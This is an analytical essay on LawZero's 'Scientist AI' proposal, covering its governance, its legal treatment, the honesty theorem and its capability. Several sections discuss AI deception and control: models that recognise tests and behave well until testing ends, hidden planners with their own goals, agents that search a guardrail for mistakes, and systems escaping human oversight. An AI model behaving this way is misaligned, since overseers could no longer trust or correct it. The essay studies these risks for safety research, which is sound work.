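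The objection applies to nearly any plan for controlling powerful AI, so it isn't a reason to prefer the present race. Bengio is comparing against a world in which one or two companies or governments control the strongest systems, and ten governments do look safer than one. Wiblin's point about armies is weaker than it sounds, because a government can take over a company based in its country or tell it what to do.

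Scientist AI does little to settle the argument, because an honest system would serve a bad coalition as well as a good one unless its guardrail stopped it. Bengio calls the guardrail's risk limit a normative choice that society has to make. In practice the coalition would set the limit, and one that wanted to misuse the system could set it wherever it liked.

Verification is a more practical difficulty. Countries such as the United States and China would sign a treaty only if they could check each other's compliance, and Bengio said there was too little research on how to do this. He said many people now thought that changes to software or even hardware could feasibly make such checks reliable. Chips might, for example, record large training runs for inspectors to review. He wanted governments to fund this research now if they hoped to sign a treaty later.

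The agreement between Canada and Germany is a small step in the direction Bengio wants. Two democracies are sharing the cost of a design that each might not have funded alone. The Sovereign Technology Alliance they launched in Munich is meant to bring in other trusted partners, and in its strategy Canada promises a multilateral alliance to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. But both alliances aim to strengthen their members, while Bengio's coalition is meant to provide safety for the whole world. The two countries' announcements don't commit them to limits on how they use AI or allow either to inspect the other.

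According to TVN24, Carney told Bloomberg two days before the funding announcement that the world needed an institution independent of AI companies to oversee the industry. Such an institution could set rules for everyone without building any AI itself. It might be easier to agree on than a joint project, and it could require companies to prove that their systems are safe, which Bengio also wants. But it wouldn't give the middle powers an AI system of their own to bargain with.

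### What a law would have to say

The European Union's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include a system that only makes predictions, and it bases many of its duties on what people use a system for rather than on whether it is an agent. Software that estimates whether someone will repay a loan counts as high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. A bank that used Scientist AI for this would have the same kind of duties as one that used any other model.

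The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has capabilities serious enough to bring extra duties, though its developer can argue otherwise. A full-scale Scientist AI would almost certainly pass that threshold. European officials may also consider how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use, which gives LawZero an argument for lighter treatment but does not exempt it.

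The Act's approach suits concerns such as unfair loan decisions, because a biased prediction can harm someone just as a biased agent can. It does less to address Bengio's concern about a system's goals. He also expects public concern to push governments towards other matters first. He told 80,000 Hours that people respond to warnings about jobs and children, so governments may regulate those and leave the more serious dangers alone.

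A law that did favour non-agentic AI would need to define it, which is difficult. For example, a delivery company might use a predictor to estimate how late each van will be, while a dispatcher decides which route each driver takes. If a programmer then adds a few lines of code that choose the route with the best estimate and send it straight to the driver, the company has an agent, even though the model hasn't changed. The company would still be complying with a law that certified only the model.

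Lawmakers could instead regulate the whole system, including the code around the model and the tools it can reach. This would cover the weekend programmer, but it would also require checking a very large number of small changes, most of them harmless. Lawmakers could limit the rule to the most capable models, as the European law does with its extra duties for large ones, and exempt delivery vans.

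Bengio's preferred rule avoids the problem of definition, because developers would have to prove a system safe whatever it is called. Tests of the finished model may not be enough for the scientists judging that proof, since the model might recognise the tests, and Bengio's guarantees depend on how the developer trained the predictor. The scientists would therefore need to see the training records and be able to tell whether they were complete. A company would lose the guarantee if it trained its predictor correctly and then added a short round of reinforcement learning to make it more popular with customers.

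## Would the predictor be honest and free of goals?

In June 2026, Bengio and his colleagues set out a case for Scientist AI that depends on developers being able to train an AI whose answers match its own estimate of what is true. Critics doubt this is possible, because training rewards any answer that scores well, and a capable model may find ways to score well without answering honestly.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

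Suppose a firm trains an AI to inspect bridges using readings from hundreds of vibration sensors, and grades its answers against the reports of experienced engineers. The AI may learn that a certain pattern of vibration means a cable is rusting from the inside, where no engineer can see. Someone then asks it whether the bridge is sound.

The AI could have earned its training score by describing the bridge, or by predicting what an engineer would write about it. Both methods give the same answer when the engineers are right, but predicting their reports scores higher when they are wrong. So an AI that has detected the rust may still answer that the bridge is sound. The firm can't easily fix this with training, because it has no correct answers for the cases its engineers get wrong.

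Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such an AI to describe the bridge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a 2021 report. The AI in this example isn't plotting anything, and the problem would exist even if no AI had goals.

Scientist AI's guardrail has to judge plans that may be too clever for people to judge. If the predictor only gives the answer a human reviewer would give, it will pass any plan that would fool that reviewer.

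Bengio thinks that today's language models represent what is true because this helps them predict text. But he told 80,000 Hours that nobody can ask them for it directly. An ordinary model answers a question as some person would in that context, and a different prompt only changes which person it imitates.

### Claims, facts and explanations

LawZero's answer starts with the software that labels the training text. The software records a tweet as "this person wrote X", with the date and place, and treats a claim in a scientific paper the same way. It records a much smaller set of statements as plain facts, namely theorems with computer-checked proofs, the outputs of programs, and direct measurements. Bengio considers programs the most important source because anyone can run one and see the output.

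Theorems contain no information about psychology, but training on them helps the model learn the factual form of writing. When Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train the system without any verified facts, Bengio said no, because the model might represent the truth internally but people would have no language in which to ask for it.

During training, the model has to explain why people wrote what they wrote. When the training data contains "Anna wrote that the mayor took a bribe", the candidate explanations must include the factual form, "the mayor took a bribe". The model has to give that statement a probability, but doesn't have to decide whether it is true. A component called the Explainer also proposes other hidden causes, such as Anna's dislike of the mayor, and the predictor gives each of these a probability too. The model is therefore trained on the factual form even in politics and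 gossip, where it has almost no verified facts. After training, users ask their questions in the factual form.

The predictor is meant to distinguish independent evidence for a claim from repetition of it. Suppose it starts with even odds that the mayor took a bribe, and that each source is twice as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent sources then double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999. If nine of them copied the tenth, they add no evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. A model that imitates text learns to repeat the accusation in both cases.

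Usually nobody knows who copied whom. Suppose the model initially gives copying and independence equal probability, and that an independent source would make the accusation two times in three if it were true and one time in three if it were false. Ten independent sources would all make it less than 2% of the time even if the mayor were guilty, whereas copies always agree. The agreement is therefore evidence of copying, and the probability that the mayor is guilty is again 0.67. But if the model has wrongly learned that the sources are independent, it will give the rumour a probability of 0.999.

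Wiblin doubted that present models are as gullible as Bengio suggested, since they mostly reject conspiracy theories however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories but said there was clearer evidence that language models reproduce prejudices most of the population shares. LawZero can therefore hope to improve most on present models where most people are wrong, but those are also the subjects on which its model has the fewest correct sources to learn from.

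The training also penalises probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose the predictor gives a drug a 30% chance of being toxic, and a patient an 80% chance of harm if it is toxic and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of harm must then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. A predictor that gave 2% would be inconsistent, and to hide the danger it would also have to falsify the other numbers and whatever depends on them. Bengio and colleagues rely heavily on this penalty, arguing that training would penalise an explanation that is plausible at every step but reaches a false conclusion.

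### What this would and wouldn't achieve

Bengio (2025) claimed only a partial solution in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He treated the predictor as a classifier with three outputs: true when the probability is close to 1, false when it is close to 0, and unknown otherwise. With enough data and computing power, he argued, people could trust the confident answers. The predictor wouldn't lie, but it might answer "unknown" even when it knew the answer.

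Most questions about harm concern the future and have no certain answer yet, so Bengio rephrases them as statements about probability. For example, "this action will hurt someone" becomes "the probability of harm, given the evidence, is between 0.90 and 0.95", a mathematical statement that is either true or false. The predictor can in principle learn to get such statements right.

The June paper defines the confident error that LawZero most wants to avoid. In one version of the definition, the predictor fails when it assigns a probability above 0.95 to a statement that deserves less than 0.90, or makes the equivalent mistake near zero. Bengio and colleagues prove that if training brings the network close to the ideal calculation on the questions it will be given, the share of such failures shrinks towards zero, though some will remain after any finite amount of training. An ordinary user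 would rarely come across one, but an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes might.

A guardrail can cope with withheld knowledge by blocking whatever it is unsure about. But if the bridge inspector answered "unknown" about the rust, the firm would have to close a bridge that might be sound or send somebody to look at it.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method doesn't completely solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the June paper also calls the problem "not fully resolved". The method covers only what the model can put into sentences, so the Explainer can't reveal any beliefs the network may hold that match no sentence.

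### Never rewarding the predictor for what happens next

Giving the predictor an honest way to answer is of little use if it gains something by lying. Bengio thinks earlier researchers gave up on oracles too soon because they assumed that developers would reward an oracle for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle could improve its future predictions by lying now to get more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict, for example by eliminating people.

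LawZero instead proposes consequence invariance, which means that the predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past data. It can learn to answer questions about consequences, such as what will happen if a factory closes, but developers may not reward it for causing any of them. They also may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because that would favour a version that had influenced events to match its forecasts. They can add what happened after release to a later model's training data as ordinary observations.

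A remaining problem is that some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose an AI that everyone trusts forecasts an election. If it publishes an 80% chance that the mayor will win, undecided voters join the likely winner and her chance becomes 80%. If it publishes 20%, her supporters stay at home and her chance becomes 20%. Either forecast would be accurate, so whatever determines which one the AI publishes may also determine who wins.

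The June paper's solution is to ask the predictor a more specific question, such as "If we published 80%, what would her chance be?", which has one right answer. The scaffolding, the readable code around the predictor, can test different figures to find those that would still be right after publication. If it finds several, it chooses by a written rule, for example preferring the one that makes some specified harm least likely. It can also publish nothing.

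Unlike the imaginary world of the 2025 design, this method accounts for the forecast's influence. Somebody still has to write the rule, and in this example the rule could decide the election. But the choice is at least made in code that people can inspect, rather than somewhere in the network.

Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical form. Roughly, if two futures mirror each other and nothing in the past favours either, training must treat them alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast of each step changes the odds of that step. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the marker from both sides to a point 5 steps right of the centre, because any pull to the right must be matched by an equal pull to the left at the mirror-image position. It could still steer the marker to the centre, which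 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and haven't analysed how many such symmetries exist in the real world.

### What the June 2026 paper proves

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail working, would raise the chance of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers.

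Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training score, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from the ideal. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1, so there is no guarantee.

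The proof is only a few lines long, and Bengio and colleagues call the result algebraic once the reader accepts that C has a limit. So the dispute is about whether R and C are small.

Their example for R is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

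The estimate depends heavily on this independence, though, for the same reason as with the ten accusers. A neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underrates slow psychological harm in general would misjudge most of the 10,000 replies at once, and in the extreme case the share rises back to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate could collapse if harmful mistakes occur together like this. They expect such a broad error to lower the predictor's training score, which would put it in a worse band that good training would get past. An appendix refines the theorem by weighting each band according to how often training ends up there.

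The argument for C is that training is consequence-invariant, meaning it contains no signal about what a predictor's answers would cause. It can therefore favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

The inequality itself requires little more than a finite C. To conclude that a real system is safe, they need much more.

| Condition | What it requires | What supports it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tagging | Software separates claims from facts, and nobody has chosen the data to steer the result | A list of requirements, without a finished algorithm |
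| Honest target | The training objective has the ideal Bayesian answer as its only best solution | A design requirement |
| Neutral starting point | The initial weighting of theories favours simple ones and is blind to their effects | An informal argument |
| Consequence invariance | No part of training, including the choice of version, depends on the effects of answers | A design rule that outsiders can't easily check |
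| Practice on safety questions | A minimum share of training questions concerns the harm in question | A design requirement |
| Small R | Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar scores | A geometric argument, not yet established for specific harms |
| Small C | Training doesn't seek out the dangerous ones by accident | An argument from consequence invariance |
| Adequate guardrail | Even the ideal predictor must keep the total risk from all its answers below the limit | Developers must check it for each use |
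| Open scaffolding | Any choice outside the predictor follows explicit rules that people have audited | A design rule |

A guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can accumulate across many answers. If each answer raised the odds of a disaster by 1% and the effects compounded, a thousand answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole system a risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but they leave the details to later work.

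Their separate argument that the predictor would be accurate assumes that the language can express a correct theory of the world, that the data carry enough information to find it, and that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. Readers who don't accept the claim about C can still accept the weaker result that a predictor is safe if it reaches the ideal and the guardrail condition holds. That result doesn't rule out danger earlier in training.

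Besides misuse and honest mistakes, the theorem leaves out groups of interacting predictors, hostile prompts, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by what the ideal predictor would expect from the data. If the data contain no hint of a danger, an honest predictor will miss it and still qualify as safe under the theorem. The theorem assumes training from scratch, so it doesn't cover LawZero's first guardrail, which would come from fine-tuning an existing model.

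LawZero (2026) described the result more boldly in its announcement of 2 July, concluding that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theorem supports part of this, because the same training objective rewards accuracy and penalises the coordinated mistakes that deception would need. But whether the predictor would be accurate enough to be useful depends on the other set of assumptions. LawZero does say in the announcement that its case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

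### A predictor that knows about itself

One complaint in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is that LawZero wants an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. This is a fair criticism of the 2025 design, which promised a system without awareness of its own situation, because some predictions depend on facts about the predictor. For example, a good forecast of a region's electricity demand has to include the data centre that runs the forecaster.

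The June design doesn't depend on such ignorance. In the election example, the predictor has to work out what effect its own published forecast would have, but it is supposed to have no preference about the outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, takes as its central principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one state of it to another.

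If the predictor turned out to have a goal, its knowledge of itself would be dangerous, because it could behave well until a test was over. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some current models may be able to tell when they are in training. Their predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder but not impossible, since the same network could reason its way to the same plan each time. So the reply to this objection depends on whether training really produces a predictor without goals.

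### A predictor that plans

On LessWrong, raymond d warned that a model that can predict a deceptive person might draw an analogy between that person and itself. Such a model would need some skill at planning, just as a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move has to get good at finding strong moves.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor must model deception and planning, but they argue that predicting an agent isn't the same as being one. They consider two ways this could go wrong.

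One possibility is that the model explains its data by positing a hidden, scheming agent. They don't see this as much of a threat, because people could find the agent by reading the explanations. An honest predictor that believed in such an agent would also expect it to do harm, so the guardrail would block more actions.

The other is a planner inside the network that has its own goals and that the Explainer wouldn't reveal, because some of the network's beliefs match no sentence. Bengio and colleagues reply that the planner would still have to act through the predictor's answers. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, it would need to give many false estimates that fit together, which the theorem makes unlikely. They conclude that safety doesn't require fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

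The reply works only if C is small. A critic could accept every step of the theorem and still argue that planners aren't rare accidents, because planning helps a model predict people. Training would then favour planning even without rewarding consequences, and might also produce a planner with a slightly wrong aim. Bengio and colleagues allow that training might concentrate dangerous predictors through ordinary features such as capability. They expect this effect to be tiny compared with the initial rarity of such predictors, but they haven't measured it.

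They do propose a way to check this. Researchers would take predictors with similar scores and see whether anything the training process can detect, such as the size of its corrections, also distinguishes those that behave badly in a test. If it does, C could be large. If it doesn't, the claim has passed this check but remains unproved.

### Whether "true" means the same thing in politics

Most of the verified facts will come from mathematics, computing and science, but the questions that worry people are about human affairs. Wiblin told Bengio he could imagine the idea of a fact carrying over well to psychology, but could also imagine it "completely falling apart".

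Bengio replied that the model would fail by being uncertain. If it had too little information about some field, it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what a user should want. This reply covers a model whose probabilities reflect its lack of information, but not one that has learned a different meaning of the word "true" without anyone noticing.

Suppose the model comes to treat "the minister lied" as meaning "a careful newspaper would conclude that the minister lied". In mathematics the two kinds of statement nearly always agree, because careful authorities accept proofs, and in politics they usually agree. They differ only when careful people are mistaken, and then the model would confidently report what those people would conclude rather than what is true.

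Bengio and colleagues argue against this. One factual statement has to explain many pieces of evidence, including translations, contradictions, measurements and the reports of hostile witnesses. They think a distorted meaning would fit some of these but not others, so the real meaning would be simpler for the model to learn. The argument is plausible when, for example, a minister's lie left traces in bank records. It is weaker for private intentions, where hardly any evidence exists apart from what people said.

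They call these assumptions premises that researchers must test, and don't claim to have proved them. When an audience member at the November 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio chose this one. He said he had arguments why the meaning of the hidden statements shouldn't drift, but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. That would catch a word whose meaning had changed altogether, but would be less likely to catch the newspaper problem, because an ordinary model has learned from the same newspapers.

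Bengio and colleagues also offer no guarantee that the model would converge on moral truth. It would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said. A guardrail can't avoid moral questions entirely, since people disagree about what counts as harm, and LawZero leaves that definition to society.

### Whether real training would meet the conditions

Commercial developers routinely break the rule of consequence invariance by testing several versions of a product on customers and keeping the most popular. Even if a developer trained five predictors exactly as LawZero prescribes, keeping the one customers liked best would make the selection depend on how the predictors' answers affected people.

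A nonprofit can avoid this more easily than a company can. But it would also have to show others that it had avoided it, and Bengio and colleagues say their mathematical version of the condition is difficult to certify from the system's behaviour. They haven't yet worked out exactly how that version relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. No one can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

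Bengio argues in part that a system need not match the theory exactly. He told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts wouldn't make much difference. He also expects that the mathematics won't cover the early, "scrappy" systems, but thinks they will probably be fine anyway. For those systems, the theory is a guide to which shortcuts to avoid, especially any training signal about consequences.

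This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the contrast with the companies, whose methods Bengio criticises for lacking strong assurances. Until somebody trains a predictor from scratch under the stated conditions, LawZero would have to use ordinary tests to show that its systems can be trusted.

### Experiments on honesty

The June paper contains no experiments, but it proposes several. The simplest ones use pairs of questions that differ in one respect. Researchers would ask the model whether a claim is true and whether a certain person would make it, and check that the two answers differ where they should. They would translate or paraphrase a question and check that the model's probability stays the same. They would also test the model in fields where it had seen almost nothing but people's claims.

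Bengio plans two larger experiments as a proof of concept. One would train small models from scratch, which he told 80,000 Hours would have fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights. The other would adapt a larger model, and he would prefer one that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Bengio reported an early finding, without figures, that most open models did worse on standard tests of ability after LawZero's researchers fine-tuned them a little on any material. He took this to mean that the models' developers had trained them too closely to the tests. This complicates the experiment on the larger model, because a drop in ability after LawZero's training might come from losing that test preparation and not from a fault in the method. He was confident that his team could find a way round this.

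The larger model's scores on tests of deception have a similar problem, because the model may recognise the tests. A better score after the new training could mean that it had become more honest, or only that it had become better at recognising the tests. Small models trained from scratch would be less likely to recognise the tests, but also less likely to show the kinds of deception that worry him.

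## Could it be capable enough, soon enough?

An honest predictor would help little if the AI agents it monitored could outwit it, or if it arrived after they had caused a disaster. Critics, as Wiblin summarises their view, think the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio thinks his design could equal or beat today's models, and that LawZero can build it fairly quickly because it reuses the AI companies' own tools, but he says LawZero still has to test the design.

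### Can an AI discover causes without acting?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the best way to do science is usually to go looking for information, as an agent does, so Bengio's team will always lag behind laboratories that let their AIs explore. Citing Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered the modern study of causal inference (working out what causes what), it also makes the stronger claim that an AI that never acts can't discover causes at all unless it starts with some causal assumptions. A correlation between two things might arise because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, something else causes both, or the sample is biased.

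Suppose a predictor has the health records of 1,000 elderly people. Of the 200 who took a certain sleeping pill, 40 (20%) later developed dementia, compared with 40 (5%) of the 800 who never took it. The pill might quadruple the risk. Or it might be harmless, and people might ask for it because dementia disturbs their sleep years before a doctor diagnoses it.

Both explanations fit the records exactly, and under both, the next person who asks for the pill has a 20% chance of dementia. If a government banned the pill, 50 people in every 1,000 would develop dementia instead of 80 under the first explanation, but the number would stay at 80 under the second.

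More records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, but a trial would. If doctors gave the pill to people chosen at random, the first explanation predicts that 20% of them would develop dementia, compared with 5% of those not given it. The second predicts 8% in both groups.

The LessWrong user says that no amount of data would help Bengio's design learn new causes, because it learns conditional probabilities, such as the chance of dementia among people who take the pill. Reinforcement learning lets an AI act and see what follows, so the user thinks Bengio has rejected the training that could teach an AI new causes.

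A reader replied that causal assumptions are easy to come by, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right about what causes what. The response was that the first assumption wouldn't solve much. The pill example supports this, because people took the pill before their diagnosis under either explanation, and nobody recorded the early illness. The second assumption is more useful. If neurologists have written that early dementia disturbs sleep, the predictor has evidence for the harmless-pill explanation. But according to the same response, the system would then be only a "knowledge indexing AI", which collects causal ideas from humans and isn't a scientist.

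This objection overlooks that the written record contains experiments as well as opinions. If somebody has already run the trial, the predictor can learn from the results without running it itself. It can also learn from accidents. For example, a factory fire might stop supplies of the pill in one region for ten years, and researchers could then compare the dementia rate there with the rate in a neighboring region. The objection therefore holds for an AI that has seen only passive records, but Bengio wants to train his on scientific data of every kind.

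Bengio and colleagues also build their June 2026 theory on the kind of causal model that Pearl developed. They want to train the predictor to answer separate questions about people who take the pill and people who are made to take it, so that it can express the difference between a correlation and a cause. In practice they would rule out any model in which an effect comes before its cause. The predictor would still need data to tell which correlations are causal. They simply require that, as the data grow, they reveal as much about causes as anything observable could. If the data can't separate two explanations, an honest predictor should report that. If it gave the two stories about the pill equal probability, its average forecast after a ban would be 65 cases, and it should report that the true figure was probably either 50 or 80.

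It could also tell people what to do next. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that anyone with a good probabilistic predictor can estimate the information gain of an experiment, which is

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the experiment

With two equally likely explanations, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. A trial big enough to settle the question would provide the whole bit. A smaller trial that pointed to the right explanation nine times in ten would provide about 0.53 bits, and another thousand ordinary health records would provide none. A hospital could use these figures to decide whether the bigger trial was worth the extra money.

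People would still have to run the experiments, which takes time. The delay hardly matters in medicine, where a dementia trial takes years whoever orders it, but it matters much more in computing. If an agent can run 500 small software experiments overnight, and a team of engineers can check and launch 20 a day, the team needs 25 working days to match one night of the agent's work. AI research consists largely of such experiments, so an AI that can't act would be at its greatest disadvantage in the field where companies are competing hardest.

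Bengio's answer is to let an agent built on the predictor choose and run experiments to gain information, with a guardrail to prevent harm. That would remove the delay, but Scientist AI's ability to keep up would then depend on the agent, whose safety the June theorem doesn't cover.

### Reasons to expect equal or better ability

Bengio said he would expect a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power. He gave several reasons, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on a working Scientist AI.

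He first points out how little would change. Developers would keep the same kind of neural network, nearly the same text and the same basic training method, and would change only the objective and how they present the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could retain all the knowledge in an ordinary language model. Someone could give it the words "the cat sat on the" and ask how likely the next word is to be "mat", then "floor", and so on through the vocabulary. The answers would reproduce an ordinary model's predictions. But this argument applies to a predictor already close to its ideal, and it leaves open how much training that would take. Bengio and colleagues call getting that close an engineering requirement and say that they haven't verified it empirically.

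Bengio also expects his system to reason better than today's models. Those models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and he says it can contain plausible nonsense because nothing forces the steps to support the conclusion. His system would break an argument into separate statements and give each a probability. Suppose it initially gives a conjecture a 60% chance of being true, and its Explainer then proposes a five-step proof. If each step has a 99% chance of being right given the ones before, the conjecture is at least 95% likely to be true. If one step has only a 50% chance and the others stay at 99%, the proof shows only that the conjecture is at least 48% likely to be true, which gives the system little reason to raise its estimate.

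The method could well help with questions that people can break into steps. It may help less with a diagnosis from an X-ray, where an experienced doctor often sees the answer without being able to say how.

His third reason has some evidence behind it. Bengio says research by him and others shows that models which use the causal structure of the world cope better when circumstances change. In the sleeping pill example, a model that had learned only that people who take the pill are at risk would raise false alarms in a country where doctors prescribed it to every tired traveller, but a model that had learned that early dementia makes people ask for it would not. However, the evidence comes from other systems, so LawZero would have to show that its own training leads a large network to find the real causes, and that the advantage is big enough to notice.

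Wiblin asked whether a Scientist AI might be bad at practical tasks. A year or two earlier, he said, models had been extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and they had needed a lot of extra training to become useful. Bengio replied that LawZero could train a Scientist AI on records of what any agent had done and what had happened as a result.

A system could probably learn a lot about booking train tickets from a million recorded bookings. It would learn less about mistakes that nobody in the records had made, whereas an agent in training would make those mistakes itself and learn from them. Bengio acknowledged that his system would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from the results of its own actions. He hopes to use AI companies' research on continual learning, which aims to let a model keep learning after its release.

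Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* gives the critics some support. It credits the rapid gains in programming during 2024 to reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that developers can check. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his training method would be closer to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and that pretraining works better than reinforcement learning. But AI companies use both, so LawZero has to show that its single method can match the combination, at least on the practical work that customers pay for.

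Scientist AI may not have to match AI agents everywhere. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. A bank that couldn't insure its agent might prefer a more reliable system, even if it was slower or knew less.

### What each version would cost

Bengio doesn't expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, but he and his co-authors give no figures. One reason to expect some extra cost is that, for each claim in the data, the Explainer has to propose hidden causes and the predictor has to score them, which an ordinary language model doesn't do in pretraining.

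Wiblin estimates that a guardrail would double a company's computing bill, assuming that the guardrail is as capable as the agent. Bengio says that using a full-size language model as a monitor also doubles the cost, so the increase would be smaller for a company that already does this.

It isn't clear that the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks. TRT World reported that at LawZero's launch Bengio called it "really important" that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent. In April 2026 he said that it wouldn't need as much computing power, because it specialises in predicting harm. Both statements can be true if judging a plan is easier than devising one. It is easy to check whether a payment goes to a known fraudster, but the guardrail may have to understand code about as well as the agent does to notice a backdoor in a software change the agent wrote. Wiblin thought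 that even a much weaker model would be useful as an independent judge, though he added that a smarter agent could still fool it.

| Version | Computing power | Does the June 2026 theorem cover it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model | Far less than full training | No | LawZero's first goal |
| Small predictors trained from scratch | Within LawZero's means | Yes, if the training meets the conditions | Part of the proof of concept |
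| Full-scale predictor trained from scratch | Billions of dollars | Yes, if the training meets the conditions | After the proof of concept, if somebody pays |
| Full-scale agent | About as much as a leading company's model | No, though Bengio says that similar mathematics applies | "More years than months" |

The cheapest version has no guarantees. The version that could compete with the companies' agents needs as much computing power as those agents do, and Bengio said his "little nonprofit" couldn't provide it.

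LawZero's philanthropic and public funding totals at most about US$245 million. Wiblin told Bengio that he was up against organisations with $100 billion, which is about 400 times as much. Bengio called even the hundreds of millions he was hoping for "peanuts" by comparison. In July, Patriquin reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have well over 300 in the years to come. He also reported that OpenAI was valued at US$852 billion in March.

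Wiblin's figure is very rough, and it overstates the current gap in computing power, because the companies use much of theirs to serve customers and LawZero needs only enough for a convincing demonstration. LawZero said in July that the computing resources Nvidia had donated would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. But the gap does matter for a full-scale agent, and it grows whenever the companies train a bigger model, because LawZero or its successor would then have to match that model.

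### Is patching worth four times as much?

In Wiblin's example, patching cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. A perfect design would remove the remaining 10 percentage points, so patching reduces the risk four times as much.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares two finished projects, and somebody deciding where to work wants to know what difference they would make by joining. Suppose thousands of people already work on patching, and a hundred more would cut the risk by another 0.2 points. If those hundred people instead added 5 percentage points to the chance that Scientist AI removes the last 10 points of risk, they would cut the risk by an expected 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, more than twice as much. If they added only 1 percentage point, the expected cut would be 0.1 points, and they would do more good by patching.

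These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the dispute over ability and timing matters so much. A sceptic who thinks Scientist AI will be too weak or too late will put its chance of success close to zero, and then the size of the remaining risk makes no difference.

Bengio, who wants people to pursue both approaches, added that trying his would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. This is a good answer for society as a whole, which can afford both, but it's less help to an engineer who can take only one job.

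The two approaches could also support each other. If patched agents still carried a 10% risk of disaster, and a guardrail prevented half of those disasters, the risk would fall to 5%. But the guardrail would have to make different mistakes from the patches. A guardrail that LawZero fine-tuned from an ordinary language model might share some of the agent's blind spots, because both would have learned from much the same text.

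### LawZero's two demonstrations

Bengio doesn't know how much time there is, so he wants what he calls an "anytime answer". LawZero should have something to offer whenever it's needed, with guarantees that get stronger the longer it works. The first step is the software that labels the training data. Engineers would decide whether a whole database counts as verified, so nobody would have to check millions of statements one by one. A library of computer-checked proofs might qualify, but a newspaper archive would not.

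The two experiments come next, one with small models trained from scratch and one with a larger model that LawZero would adapt. The small models would be too weak to compete commercially, but LawZero could fairly compare each with an ordinary model trained on the same data. LawZero will need rival models whose developers have published their training data, which many don't.

Bengio hopes that deception in the larger model will fall steadily as the new training continues, while ability stays level. This model would be close to something a company could use, and Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence that the approach is safe and accurate.

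Ability will be hard to measure, because most of the open models LawZero tried scored lower on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, after any fine-tuning. If a model's score on a mathematics test fell from 70 to 62 after LawZero's training, the new method might have reduced the model's ability, or the fine-tuning might only have erased test material the model had memorized.

One way to measure the method's effect on the score would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model for just as long on ordinary text. If that copy scored 63, the method itself would have lowered the score by only one point. LawZero could also write new tests that no developer had seen. Bengio didn't say which solution he had in mind.

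Even good results wouldn't show whether the planned agent can do office work or write software as well as the companies' agents, because both experiments, as he described them, concern the predictor. And a method that works on a model with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights might fail, or work better, on a far larger one. Finding out would require a full-scale model, which the experiments are meant to persuade someone to pay for.

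As of late 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from either experiment. In July its vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that LawZero saw several ways companies might eventually use its work, including building its methods into the products of firms such as Cohere, a Canadian AI company. She said LawZero would "maybe" end up with a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

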